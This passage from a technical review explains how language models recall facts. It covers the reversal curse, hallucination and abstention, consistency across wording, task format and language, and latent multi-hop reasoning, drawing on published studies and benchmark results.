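How much each cause contributes depends on the measure. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the gain to recalled facts, but they mainly counted whether any of up to 100 answers was right. For single answers, ordinary thinking scored 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, only slightly above the scores with filler, so extra computation seems to account for most of the single-answer gain. Thinking may also help by restating a question in a format that suits how the model stored the fact.

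Recalling facts is risky because the model can get them wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact recalled during thinking. On SimpleQA Verified, final answers were right 41.4% of the time when all the recalled facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions lead to more errors of both kinds, which explains part of this difference. A smaller gap remained between different attempts at the same question. This suggests that false facts lead the model to wrong answers, although a bad start to an attempt could also cause both errors without one causing the other. Keeping only the attempts whose recalled facts were all true would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%.

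### Training a model to recall

Developers have mostly trained models to reason about mathematics and code, but Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tried training one to reason about facts. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The model reasoned about questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA and received a full reward for exactly the right answer and half for a longer answer that contained it. The reward did not depend on the reasoning.

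| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

These scores allow for answers in different forms. By exact match, the TriviaQA score rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, but a good deal of that must come from the model learning to answer briefly. The improvement on other tests suggests the model learned something general about recalling facts, though the gain on SimpleQA was not statistically significant.

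Training didn't visibly improve the model's thinking, which grew from 94 to 107 tokens on average. Where the trained model succeeded and the original failed, the trained model often just named the right answer sooner. This fits the results for filler, since useful thinking doesn't have to look like an argument. But the training may only have made the model better at guessing which of its first ideas are right.

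### When there is nothing to recall

Pretraining does not teach a model to decline to answer when it has not stored the fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that factual errors follow from learning to imitate text. A birthday can't be worked out from other facts, so a model that hasn't learned it can only produce a plausible date. The analysis uses the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample, which is a good estimate of how much the sample is missing. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound applies to models that have learned to match the distribution of their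 training text. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid the errors, but it would predict text very badly.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to decline to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, does this. An attribution graph is a partial map of the internal steps that led to one output. It describes those steps in terms of features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept.

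Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, the model answered "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, it said that it could not find a sports figure of that name. The graph suggests how this works:

1. Features for "can't answer" are active by default whenever the model is in a conversation with a user.
2. An unfamiliar name activates further features that strengthen them.
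3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones and let the model reply.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by turning up the "known answer" features for Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport. When they turned the same features down for Jordan, it sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" instead of basketball.

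This arrangement can fail when the model recognises a name but has not stored the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, and turning them down far enough made the model decline to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's less famous authors.

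The account is incomplete. The changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and turning up the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. But in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues had found similar signals for known and unknown names by a different method, and changing these signals made a chat model invent answers about unknown names or refuse to answer about known ones. The signal for an unknown name also weakened the attention heads that normally extract facts about a subject. A model that wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar could therefore fail to state a fact it has stored.

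### Wrong answers and silence

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models for much of the guessing that survives fine-tuning. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so guessing is always at least as good as declining. If a wrong answer costs a point, the average becomes

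p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

and guessing only pays when p is above one half. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising models for admitting uncertainty, because a few separate tests for false answers won't change what developers aim for.

One test that does count wrong answers against a model is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, from a company that compares AI models. Its index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. When the test appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero. By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 and answered 79% of the questions correctly, which means that about 12% of its answers were wrong. For two older models, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives the accuracy and the "hallucination rate", the share of questions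 not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer. These figures give the following approximate breakdown:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 33% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 40% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

The hallucination rate can mislead on its own. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the best rate, at 1%. A model that small can't answer many of the questions correctly, so it must have declined nearly all of them. Fable 5.2 is far more useful, even though it gives a wrong answer more than half of the time when it doesn't give the right one.

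## Does the answer depend on how the question is put?

In the test by Calderon and colleagues, a model counts as knowing a fact only if it can answer four questions about it, which differ in wording and direction. A user can also change the task format to multiple choice or true/false, or ask in another language. All of these queries would retrieve the same record from a database, but some of the changes affect a language model's answers much more than others.

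### Wording

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT and similar models with 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. Two patterns for the same relation were "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" and "Seinfeld premiered on ___". The paper measured consistency as the share of pairs of patterns for the same relation to which the model gave the same answer, right or wrong. The model could choose only from answers that fit the relation, which made agreement easier.

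BERT-large was the most consistent model, giving the same answer to both patterns in 61.1% of pairs. For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, it correctly completed "was born in" with Amsterdam, but completed "is native to" with Madagascar. Its consistency was 92% for capitals and 44% for owners. It completed a relation's standard pattern correctly for 48.1% of facts, but completed all the relation's patterns correctly for only 29.5%.

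Elazar and colleagues also trained the smaller BERT-base to give similar probabilities whatever the pattern. Training on three relations raised its consistency on 25 others from 58.2% to 64.0%. When they left out the accompanying ordinary fill-in-the-blank training, consistency reached 80.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. Consistency is easy to achieve if the answers don't have to be right, since a model that always gives a relation's most common answer is perfectly consistent.

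Newer models are less sensitive to wording, though the tests differ too much to put a number on the improvement. Calderon and colleagues found no overall effect of wording in recent models, though individual answers may still have changed. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, looked at individual questions. They put 250 questions about obscure facts to two open models in 11 English wordings each:

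| Model | Right in every wording | Wrong in every wording | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 70 | 104 | 76 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37 | 88 | 125 |

So of the questions that GLM could answer in at least one wording, it failed about half in another, and Qwen failed about three-quarters. Requiring a right answer in all 11 wordings is a much stricter test than comparing pairs of wordings. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right on each wording would be right on all 11 for only 57% of questions (0.95¹¹).

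*Hallucination-R1* (2026) examines questions that a model answers correctly as first worded but not when they are paraphrased. It treats these failures as a sign that the model may have the fact but can't recall it reliably. That is plausible, but one right answer among several wrong ones can also be a lucky guess.

### Direction

Reversing a question can do far more damage than rewording it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about invented celebrities. For 30 of the facts, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The training data contained 30 wordings of each fact, all in the same order. Berglund and colleagues then tested the model in both orders, using new wordings:

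| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) points out that each description fits only one person, so the models didn't fail because the questions had several possible answers. For the facts with the name first, Berglund and colleagues also checked the probability of the right name given the description. It was no higher than that of a random name from the training data, so training had not created even a weak link in the reverse direction.

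Changing the model's size or family, adding more facts, and adding training examples that stated other facts in both orders did not help models recall facts in the reverse order. The effect isn't limited to names. Llama models trained on instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer" later gave the right answer over 80% of the time, but less than 7% of the time when the instructions put the answer before the question. A model can easily reverse a statement that appears in its prompt, so it can do the necessary reasoning but can't apply it to facts it has stored.

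Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked for each parent's child, GPT-4 gave the right name for only 33%. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name her son. This is weaker evidence than the test with invented facts, because the list contained only parents that GPT-4 had named correctly. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals. However, the first Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

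The likely cause is that these models learn to predict text from left to right. For a sentence with the name first, training raises

log P(name) + log P(description | name)

The second term rewards changes that help predict the description from the name. Neither term rewards predicting the name from the description, because the name comes before the description in the text. A correction could in principle store the link in both directions, but training makes only the changes that improve the current prediction. Berglund and colleagues offer this as a sketch of an explanation. The simple matrix memory described earlier, which returns Paris for France but not France for Paris, has the same limitation.

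Some evidence supports this explanation. Berglund and colleagues cite Grosse and colleagues (2023), who estimated how much individual training texts influence a model's output. Texts that mentioned two things in the same order as the test had much more influence than texts that reversed the order. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, an earlier model in the GLM-4.5-Air family that learned by filling in missing stretches of text. On the same reversed facts, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. Changing Llama's fine-tuning method raised its score by about 70 points.

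But learning to fill in blanks doesn't guarantee that a model can recall a fact in both directions. Youssef, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *The Queen of England is not England's Queen*, asked models a question, then used each answer to ask the reverse question. If a model names Berlin as the capital of Malta, it passes if it then names Malta as the country whose capital is Berlin. The test therefore measures coherence separately from accuracy.

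BERT-base passed 10.8% of the time, and the best model, a version of T5 trained to fill in missing names, passed 17.1% of the time. GPT-2, which predicts from left to right, passed only 2.1% of the time, even though it could choose only from a list of names. These scores make the models look worse than they were, since only two of the 41 relations were one-to-one, and most models did well on those. After answering that the University of Bern is in Bern, for example, a model had to get from Bern back to that university, and Youssef and colleagues could rule out other correct answers only if their dataset listed them. Adding a Wikipedia paragraph that stated the fact raised the scores to between 31% and 50%, so the models were much better at finding both names in a text than in their parameters.

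The most direct remedy is to train on both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, but kept names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversed facts than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. They also did better on standard tests than ordinary models trained on the same texts, though using both directions doubled the number of training tokens. Golovneva and colleagues argue that collecting more text won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many will appear in only one order however large the corpus is.

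The problem is now much smaller for the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. Thinking reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 points to 2, perhaps because the model could generate candidates and check each one in the direction it had learned. But frontier models have probably been trained on many of these facts in both orders, so this doesn't show that they can reverse a fact they learned in only one order.

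### Task format

Changing a question's format changes what the model has to output, which may be a name, an option number or the word "True". Elhelo and colleagues tested whether models use the same stored fact in each format. They chose 230 well-known facts, such as countries' capitals and the instruments that musicians play, and tested each one in six formats, with ten wordings per format. In three formats, the model had to produce the answer by continuing a sentence, filling in a blank or answering an open question. In the other three, it had to recognise the answer in a multiple-choice question, a true-or-false question or a question such as which option is *not* the capital of France.

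They followed these facts through 105 saved versions, or checkpoints, of the open model OLMo-3-7B. If every format uses the same store, a fact that the model has learned in one format should be available in any other format it can handle. As a formula, for fact f and format t:

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other formats), E(t))

E(f, t) is the first checkpoint at which the model reliably gives fact f in format t, meaning with an average probability above 0.6 after adjusting for guessing. E(f, other formats) is the first checkpoint at which it reliably gives f in any other format. E(t) is the first checkpoint at which it reliably gives at least a quarter of all the facts in format t. For example, if the model learns to answer an open question about France's capital by checkpoint 5 and can handle multiple choice by checkpoint 7, it should also choose Paris in multiple choice by checkpoint 7.

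Of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that they could test, 47.9% broke this prediction. In a model with 32 billion parameters, 50.3% did. Facts that the model could already produce usually carried over better than facts that it could only recognise:

| Format in which the model already had the fact | Facts that appeared in another format on time |
|---|---|
| Producing the answer | 40% to 90% |
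| Recognising the answer | 3% to 42% |

These ranges leave out carry-over to true-or-false, which was higher from every format.

The 47.9% figure probably overstates how separate the formats are. A fact that appears one checkpoint late counts the same as one that never appears, and a model that gives a quarter of the facts in a format may still be learning that format. Facts carried over least well to continuing a sentence, at 31.9%, although this was one of the first formats the model learned. But "The capital city of France is" can also continue with "a" or "one", which lowers the probability of "Paris" even if the model knows the answer.

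A second test doesn't depend on when the model learned each format. Elhelo and colleagues split up the log-probability of the right answer:

log p = average + fact + format + (fact × format) + wording

The fourth term would be zero if the format didn't affect how well a model knows a fact. In the finished 7B model, it accounted for 23% of the variation, while the fact accounted for 35% and the format for 3%. Differences between wordings accounted for the remaining 39%. Wording therefore affects the model's confidence a good deal, even if it often doesn't change the answer.

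### Removing a fact from one format

Elhelo and colleagues then looked inside four other models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For one fact in one format, such as France's capital as an open question, they looked for a small set of attention heads and neurons that met three conditions:

- **Necessary:** the model fails when the experimenter sets their output to zero.
- **Sufficient:** the experimenter replaces "France" with "xx" in the question and copies in these components' activations from the original question. The model answers "Paris" again.
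- **Specific:** neither change has much effect on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format.

They found these sets by training a mask, a list with an on-off switch for every head and neuron. Over 2,500 steps, a program adjusted the switches to reduce

L = L(necessary) + L(sufficient) + L(specific) + β·L(size)

Each of the first three terms penalizes missing one of the conditions, and the last penalizes a large set. They used five wordings for the search and two others for the results. They also prevented the sets for different formats of the same fact from sharing components.

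In the example shown, official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing a set of neurons lowered accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Copying in the activations restored 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost by hiding the country's name. The 27-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with losses of 10% to 93% on the target and changes of at most 2% elsewhere. Even when the sets were allowed to overlap, those for two formats of the same fact shared only about 5% of their neurons.

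These results rule out the simple view that a model stores each fact in one shared record and uses separate machinery for each format. If it did, removing a fact's record would impair recall of that fact in every format, and removing the machinery for one format would impair recall of every fact in that format.

But the search rewarded specificity, so it would tend to find components like these if they existed. If a model used hundreds of shared neurons for France's capital and a few extra ones for open questions, the search would choose only the extra ones. Testing on new wordings makes it less likely that the sets are accidents of phrasing, but it doesn't show how much of the fact is stored outside them. Copying activations doesn't show this either, because a component's activations may already contain information that shared neurons in earlier layers have retrieved. Elhelo and colleagues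 accept that other parameters may contribute. Their results are good evidence that storage is partly separate, but not that a model has a complete copy of each fact for every format.

The same method offers an explanation for why thinking helps. For the countries of landmarks in Gemma-2-9B, Elhelo and colleagues compared direct answers with answers after step-by-step reasoning:

| Components removed | Accuracy lost, direct answer | Accuracy lost, with thinking |
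|---|---|---|
| Those for the format of the question | 20% to 72% | 12% to 30% |
| Those for the most damaging other format | at most 8% | 11% to 31% |

Thinking made the model less dependent on the components for the question's own format and more dependent on those for other formats. A model that thinks can first write that the Kharga Oasis is in Egypt, which is much like continuing a sentence, and then match "Egypt" to the options. The second row may have a simpler explanation, though. A model generates many more words when it thinks, so a small fault has more chances to do harm.

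### How separate components can give the same answer

Smaller models use different components for different question formats, yet wording makes little difference to how often frontier models answer correctly. These findings are compatible because several partly separate stores can agree if training has put the right answer in each, and a frontier model has probably seen most well-known facts in many forms. The smaller models also gave consistent answers in the study by Elhelo and colleagues, who only searched for components of facts that the models already answered correctly at least 75% to 85% of the time in every format. The separate components showed up only when the researchers removed some of them.

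Rewording a question is also a smaller change than switching to another format. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" both contain the name "France", which the model uses to retrieve facts about the country, and both require it to produce "Paris". In multiple choice, the model has to compare the options and produce the number of one of them.

Nobody outside the companies can search a closed frontier model for such components, because the search requires access to the model's parameters. The results for open models may not apply to less familiar facts either, because the search left out any fact that a model could give in only some formats. Those are the facts where separate storage would matter most to a user.

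### Language

A model that learns a fact in one language also may or may not be able to recall it in another. To study when it can, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained small models (about 2 million parameters) on invented births and deaths described in two artificial languages. Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. The models were over 99% accurate when tested in a language in which the fact had appeared. In the other language, their accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the training data.

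The difference arose early in training. In models that later did badly across languages, activations went through a phase in which they were more alike for different facts in one language than for the same fact in two. Blum and colleagues measured this with a unification score:

U = average of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

Here X and Y are the sets of activations for one fact in each of the two languages, and sim is their average similarity. The score is close to 1 if the language makes little difference. Across many models, the score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language.

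Two properties of the training text made models more likely to store facts separately for each language. One was how much the language of a text reveals about the answer. If people in Greek texts are mostly born in Athens, recognising Greek helps a model guess the city before it has learned anything about the person. Blum and colleagues added new people so that each city and year was equally common in both languages, and transfer between the languages improved. Adding the same people in a way that increased the differences between the languages made transfer worse, even though the number of facts stated in both languages was the same each time.

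The other property was how easy the languages were to tell apart. Transfer improved when the models read single characters instead of whole words, which made the languages harder to distinguish. It got worse again when one of the languages was written in capitals.

These "languages" were only sets of sentence templates, with names and cities spelled the same in both. But Blum and colleagues found a related pattern in four open models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters. The more vocabulary a language shared with English, the more consistent the models' answers tended to be across the two languages (average correlation 0.69).

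In ordinary pretraining, models seem to learn most facts separately in each language. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the training of an earlier OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. They estimated a fact's frequency in each language by counting the documents that contained both its subject and its answer in that language. Late in training, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of correct recall. Frequency alone predicted the recall of individual facts less reliably, and these predictions were correct 84% of the time in Greek but only 60% of the time in Spanish.

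Predictions were less accurate for Spanish, French, Catalan and Turkish partly because the model recalled many facts that were rare in those languages. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these cases to transfer from English, which occurred mainly early in training and for relations involving names. All four languages use the Latin alphabet, and Turkish is unrelated to English, whereas Greek is distantly related. The alphabet therefore seems to matter more than the language family, as expected from Blum and colleagues' account.

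Some of this transfer may not require the model to connect the languages. "Paris" is spelled the same in English and French, so an association learned from English text could produce the right answer to a French question. The shared spelling also affects the frequency counts, because a document that mentions France and Paris could be in either language.

Larger models still give different answers in different languages. Bandarkar and colleagues asked their 250 questions in 31 languages, and neither GLM-4.5-Air nor Qwen3-30B-A3B answered any of them correctly in every language. GLM answered 158 correctly in some languages but not in others. In English, it answered 70 correctly in all 11 wordings, but the comparison is slightly unfair because 31 languages give a model more chances to fail than 11 wordings do.

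They used these failures to look for parts of the network that several languages share. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which for each token use 8 of the 128 small blocks, or experts, in a layer. Across three sets of questions, Bandarkar and colleagues looked for experts that a model used more in the languages where it answered a question correctly than in those where it failed. They found about 20 per question, out of about 6,000 in the whole model. They then switched these off and asked the question again:

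| Experts switched off | Correct answers lost, GLM-4.5-Air | Correct answers lost, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for this question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number chosen at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

For 69 of 381 questions, GLM could no longer answer in any language. This suggests that GLM often uses some of the same experts to recall a fact in different languages, even though its answers vary between them. It doesn't show how much the languages share, because the method looks only for what the successful languages have in common. The experts may help with retrieval without storing the fact, and making the model use them more often did not improve its answers.

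Switching off experts had much less effect on questions that the model had answered correctly in over 80% of languages. Bandarkar and colleagues cautiously suggest that the model stores such facts more robustly. They also found signs that a model can reach an answer by another route when they disable the usual one. Other researchers similarly found alternative paths through the layers of Llama and Qwen. A model may therefore be consistent about well-known facts because it has several ways of recalling them, unlike a database, which is consistent because it holds only one record of each fact.

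## Can a model combine facts it learned separately?

A database can find the capital of the country where the Kharga Oasis is by joining the record that places the oasis in Egypt with the one that gives Cairo as Egypt's capital. It can also sort people by birth date or list everyone born in October. A language model may reliably recall all these facts and still fail to combine them, especially if it has to answer immediately.

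### Using a fact instead of repeating it

In another part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a model could use facts about their invented people, and not only recall them. Their small model had been trained on five varied biographies per person and could recall almost every birth date and 98% of majors. They gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99, such as 28 for Communications and 99 for Music, so that the model would have to learn a new ranking. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about up to 50,000 people and tested it on the other 50,000.

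In one version of the training, the model always answered at once. In another, half of the examples gave the relevant facts before the answer, such as "Communications; Music" before "−71". These are the results with the largest training set:

| Question | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the person's birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Is one person's birth month later than another's? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
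| What remainder does the major's score leave when divided by 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Is one person's major luckier than another's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier is it? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The 95.3% accuracy at telling even months from odd ones is less impressive than it looks, because there are only 12 months to classify and the model needed training questions about 10,000 people to reach even 75.9%. When asked which of two majors was luckier, a larger model did barely better than guessing, even after 2.5 million training examples. Training the model to write out the facts before answering didn't help much when it later had to answer without writing them.

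The last row of the table shows that once the model had written "Communications; Music", it could recall both scores and subtract one from the other without writing anything more. But it couldn't get from a person to a major and then to that major's score without first writing down the major.

Models could even have trouble recalling part of a fact. Some gave the full date "October 2, 1996" correctly but couldn't give the year alone, apparently because the training text always put the month and day first. When the biographies always named a person's company before its city, a model could give the company and then the city, but it did very badly when asked for the city first.

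The models could hardly ever name a person when given all six of the person's attributes, unless the biographies had put attributes before names. This is another example of the reversal curse. Writing out intermediate steps can sometimes get around it. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with the new number. This works only because Bible texts put a number next to each verse.

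Allen-Zhu and Li suspected that these weaknesses were inherent and that larger models would not easily overcome them. GPT-4 could state celebrities' birth dates 99% of the time, but it correctly compared the dates of people born between 1900 and 1950 only 71.1% of the time. For people born between 1900 and 1910, its accuracy was 52.3%, though dates within one decade are harder to compare in any case because they are closer together.

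### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A two-hop question requires two stored facts, one leading to the other, such as Anya's major and that major's score. Lindsey and colleagues traced one inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas, or it might associate Dallas directly with Austin, perhaps from a similar sentence in its training text.

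In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut to "Austin" that didn't depend on Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the chain by changing features inside the model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made it answer with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and turned on California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied on the shortcut alone, replacing the Texas features should not have changed its answer.

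The smaller open model Llama 3.1 8B seems to take similar steps. *ADAG* (2026), which presents a method for automatically labelling parts of attribution graphs, asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Intervening on a group of components labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%, as if it had been asked only for the state. When the intervention was on a group labelled "Dallas Texas", the model still gave "Austin" a probability of 52.7%, and it gave "Oklahoma" 22.1%.

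One traced example doesn't show how often a model combines facts in this way. This is hard to measure because a model can also answer a two-hop question correctly through a shortcut, when the beginning and end of the chain often occur together in text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues tried to rule out this shortcut in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025). One kind of question was which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They left out questions where the person and the answer might have appeared together in training text. But outside researchers can't search a closed model's training data, so some shortcuts may remain.

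### Two invented facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out shortcuts by inventing both facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional people, with 30 wordings of each question and answer. One training document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such pairs of facts, the training also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The test used 243 other pairs, which the models had seen only as separate facts.

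All four models could recall the separate facts, and they could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. In the two open models, the loss on the right answers was also about the same as on answers shuffled between questions, so these models gave the right city about as much probability as a city from another question.

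The order of the layers can't be the whole explanation for this. A model goes through its layers only once before it produces a word, so if it looks up Russ's spouse, Hay, in layer 20 but stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it has already passed the layer it needs. But if facts were spread randomly over the layers, about half of the chains would be in the right order. When Balesni and colleagues trained Llama to store marriages in the lower layers and birthplaces in higher ones, its answers stayed close to chance. Training it to represent "Hay" partway through the network didn't help either, because the model didn't learn to do this for new questions.

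They suspect that the model represents Hay in two different ways. When it learns who Russ's spouse is, Hay is an output. When it learns where Hay was born, Hay is an input. The simple matrix memory described earlier has the same difficulty. With k for keys and v for values, it would store the two facts as

W = v(Hay)·k(Russ)ᵀ + v(Showing)·k(Hay)ᵀ

Looking up Russ returns v(Hay). Looking up that result returns v(Showing) with a weight of

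k(Hay)·v(Hay)

If Hay's key and value point in unrelated directions, this weight is close to zero and the second lookup fails. But when the model writes "Hay", the word becomes part of its input, and the model can use it as a key. A real network has many layers that could turn a value into a key, but the network has to learn to do this.

Models did better when the two facts appeared together. Llama combined some facts that had appeared in the same training document, and some that were both in the prompt. But training on both facts in one document may have linked Russ to Showing directly, so the same-document result is weaker evidence that the model combined the facts.

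### One new fact and one old one

In a further experiment, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that also required a fact from pretraining, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. Without writing out any steps, the model answered correctly about 20% of the time. It recalled the invented facts over 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, so it combined the facts in perhaps a third of the cases where it knew both. No training text connected Nadia to Scala's creator, so the model must have combined the facts itself.

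Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, found that models fine-tuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" could correctly name the language that people in John Doe's city speak. According to Feng and colleagues, some components store the new fact as changes to their weights, while others query those components and turn the result into an answer. The model learns to query and process facts during pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to add the new fact.

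This might explain why the models failed with two invented facts. During pretraining, a model has many occasions to use Tokyo as an intermediate step, so it may already have a way of getting from a retrieved "Tokyo" to "Japanese", but nothing in pretraining prepared it to do the same with Hay. Balesni and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Feng and colleagues also found that models can learn facts in both early and late layers, which leads to different kinds of generalisation. It makes sense that the layer would matter, because a model that stores John Doe's city only in its last few layers can output the city but has no layers left to look up the language spoken there. The experiment that forced facts into the right order suggests that a suitable layer is necessary but not enough.

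Even facts from pretraining differ in how useful they are for further inference. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support inferences in a given task, from "inert" ones, which a model can only recall. During fine-tuning, a model learns an arbitrary association, such as "crab" for Paris, which it may then extend to Munich using what it already stores about the two cities. How easily a linear method could read the stored facts before fine-tuning predicted this extension better than how well the model recalled them.

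### Newer models without thinking

Recent models are much better at combining facts, according to tests published in January 2026. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Few texts would connect Tesla with radon, and always giving the most common answer would have scored under 5%. The models had to answer immediately:

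| Model | Two facts in a chain | Three facts in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Filler after the question, the numbers from 1 to 300, helped Claude and Gemini reach their scores. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on chains of two facts and 18% on chains of three. Every model was at or near chance on chains of four.

Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the individual facts 99.7% of the time and, with thinking, answered 96.8% of the combined questions correctly, so the individual facts were not the obstacle. Gemini's scores are less certain because Greenblatt could not switch off its thinking, only discourage it in the prompt. He estimates a slightly under 10% chance that hidden thinking greatly inflated those scores.

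Models are still much worse at using one retrieved fact to find another than at retrieving two facts independently. When asked for the sum of two numbers they had to recall, such as uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, they scored 7.3% and 36.0%. The extra step only requires knowing the periodic table, but the model has to look up the element using a sum it has computed and not written down.

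Opus 4.5 followed chains of two or three steps perfectly when the prompt contained tables of all the necessary facts and repeated them with the question. Its trouble therefore comes from having to find each fact in its parameters rather than from following chains in general.

These results count against the view that models can't combine stored facts without writing out their reasoning. Still, 60% is far below the near-perfect scores that models get with thinking. Stronger models released since then may have narrowed the gap.

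### Listing everything a model knows

So far, researchers have chosen the facts and asked the model to connect them. Contradictions might lie in places that nobody thought to ask about. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) tried to avoid this limitation by having GPT-4o-mini write out a knowledge base, called GPTKB:

1. Ask the model for facts about one subject as triplets. The chosen subject was Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined a machine for linking documents.
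2. Pick out the people, places and other things that the answers name.
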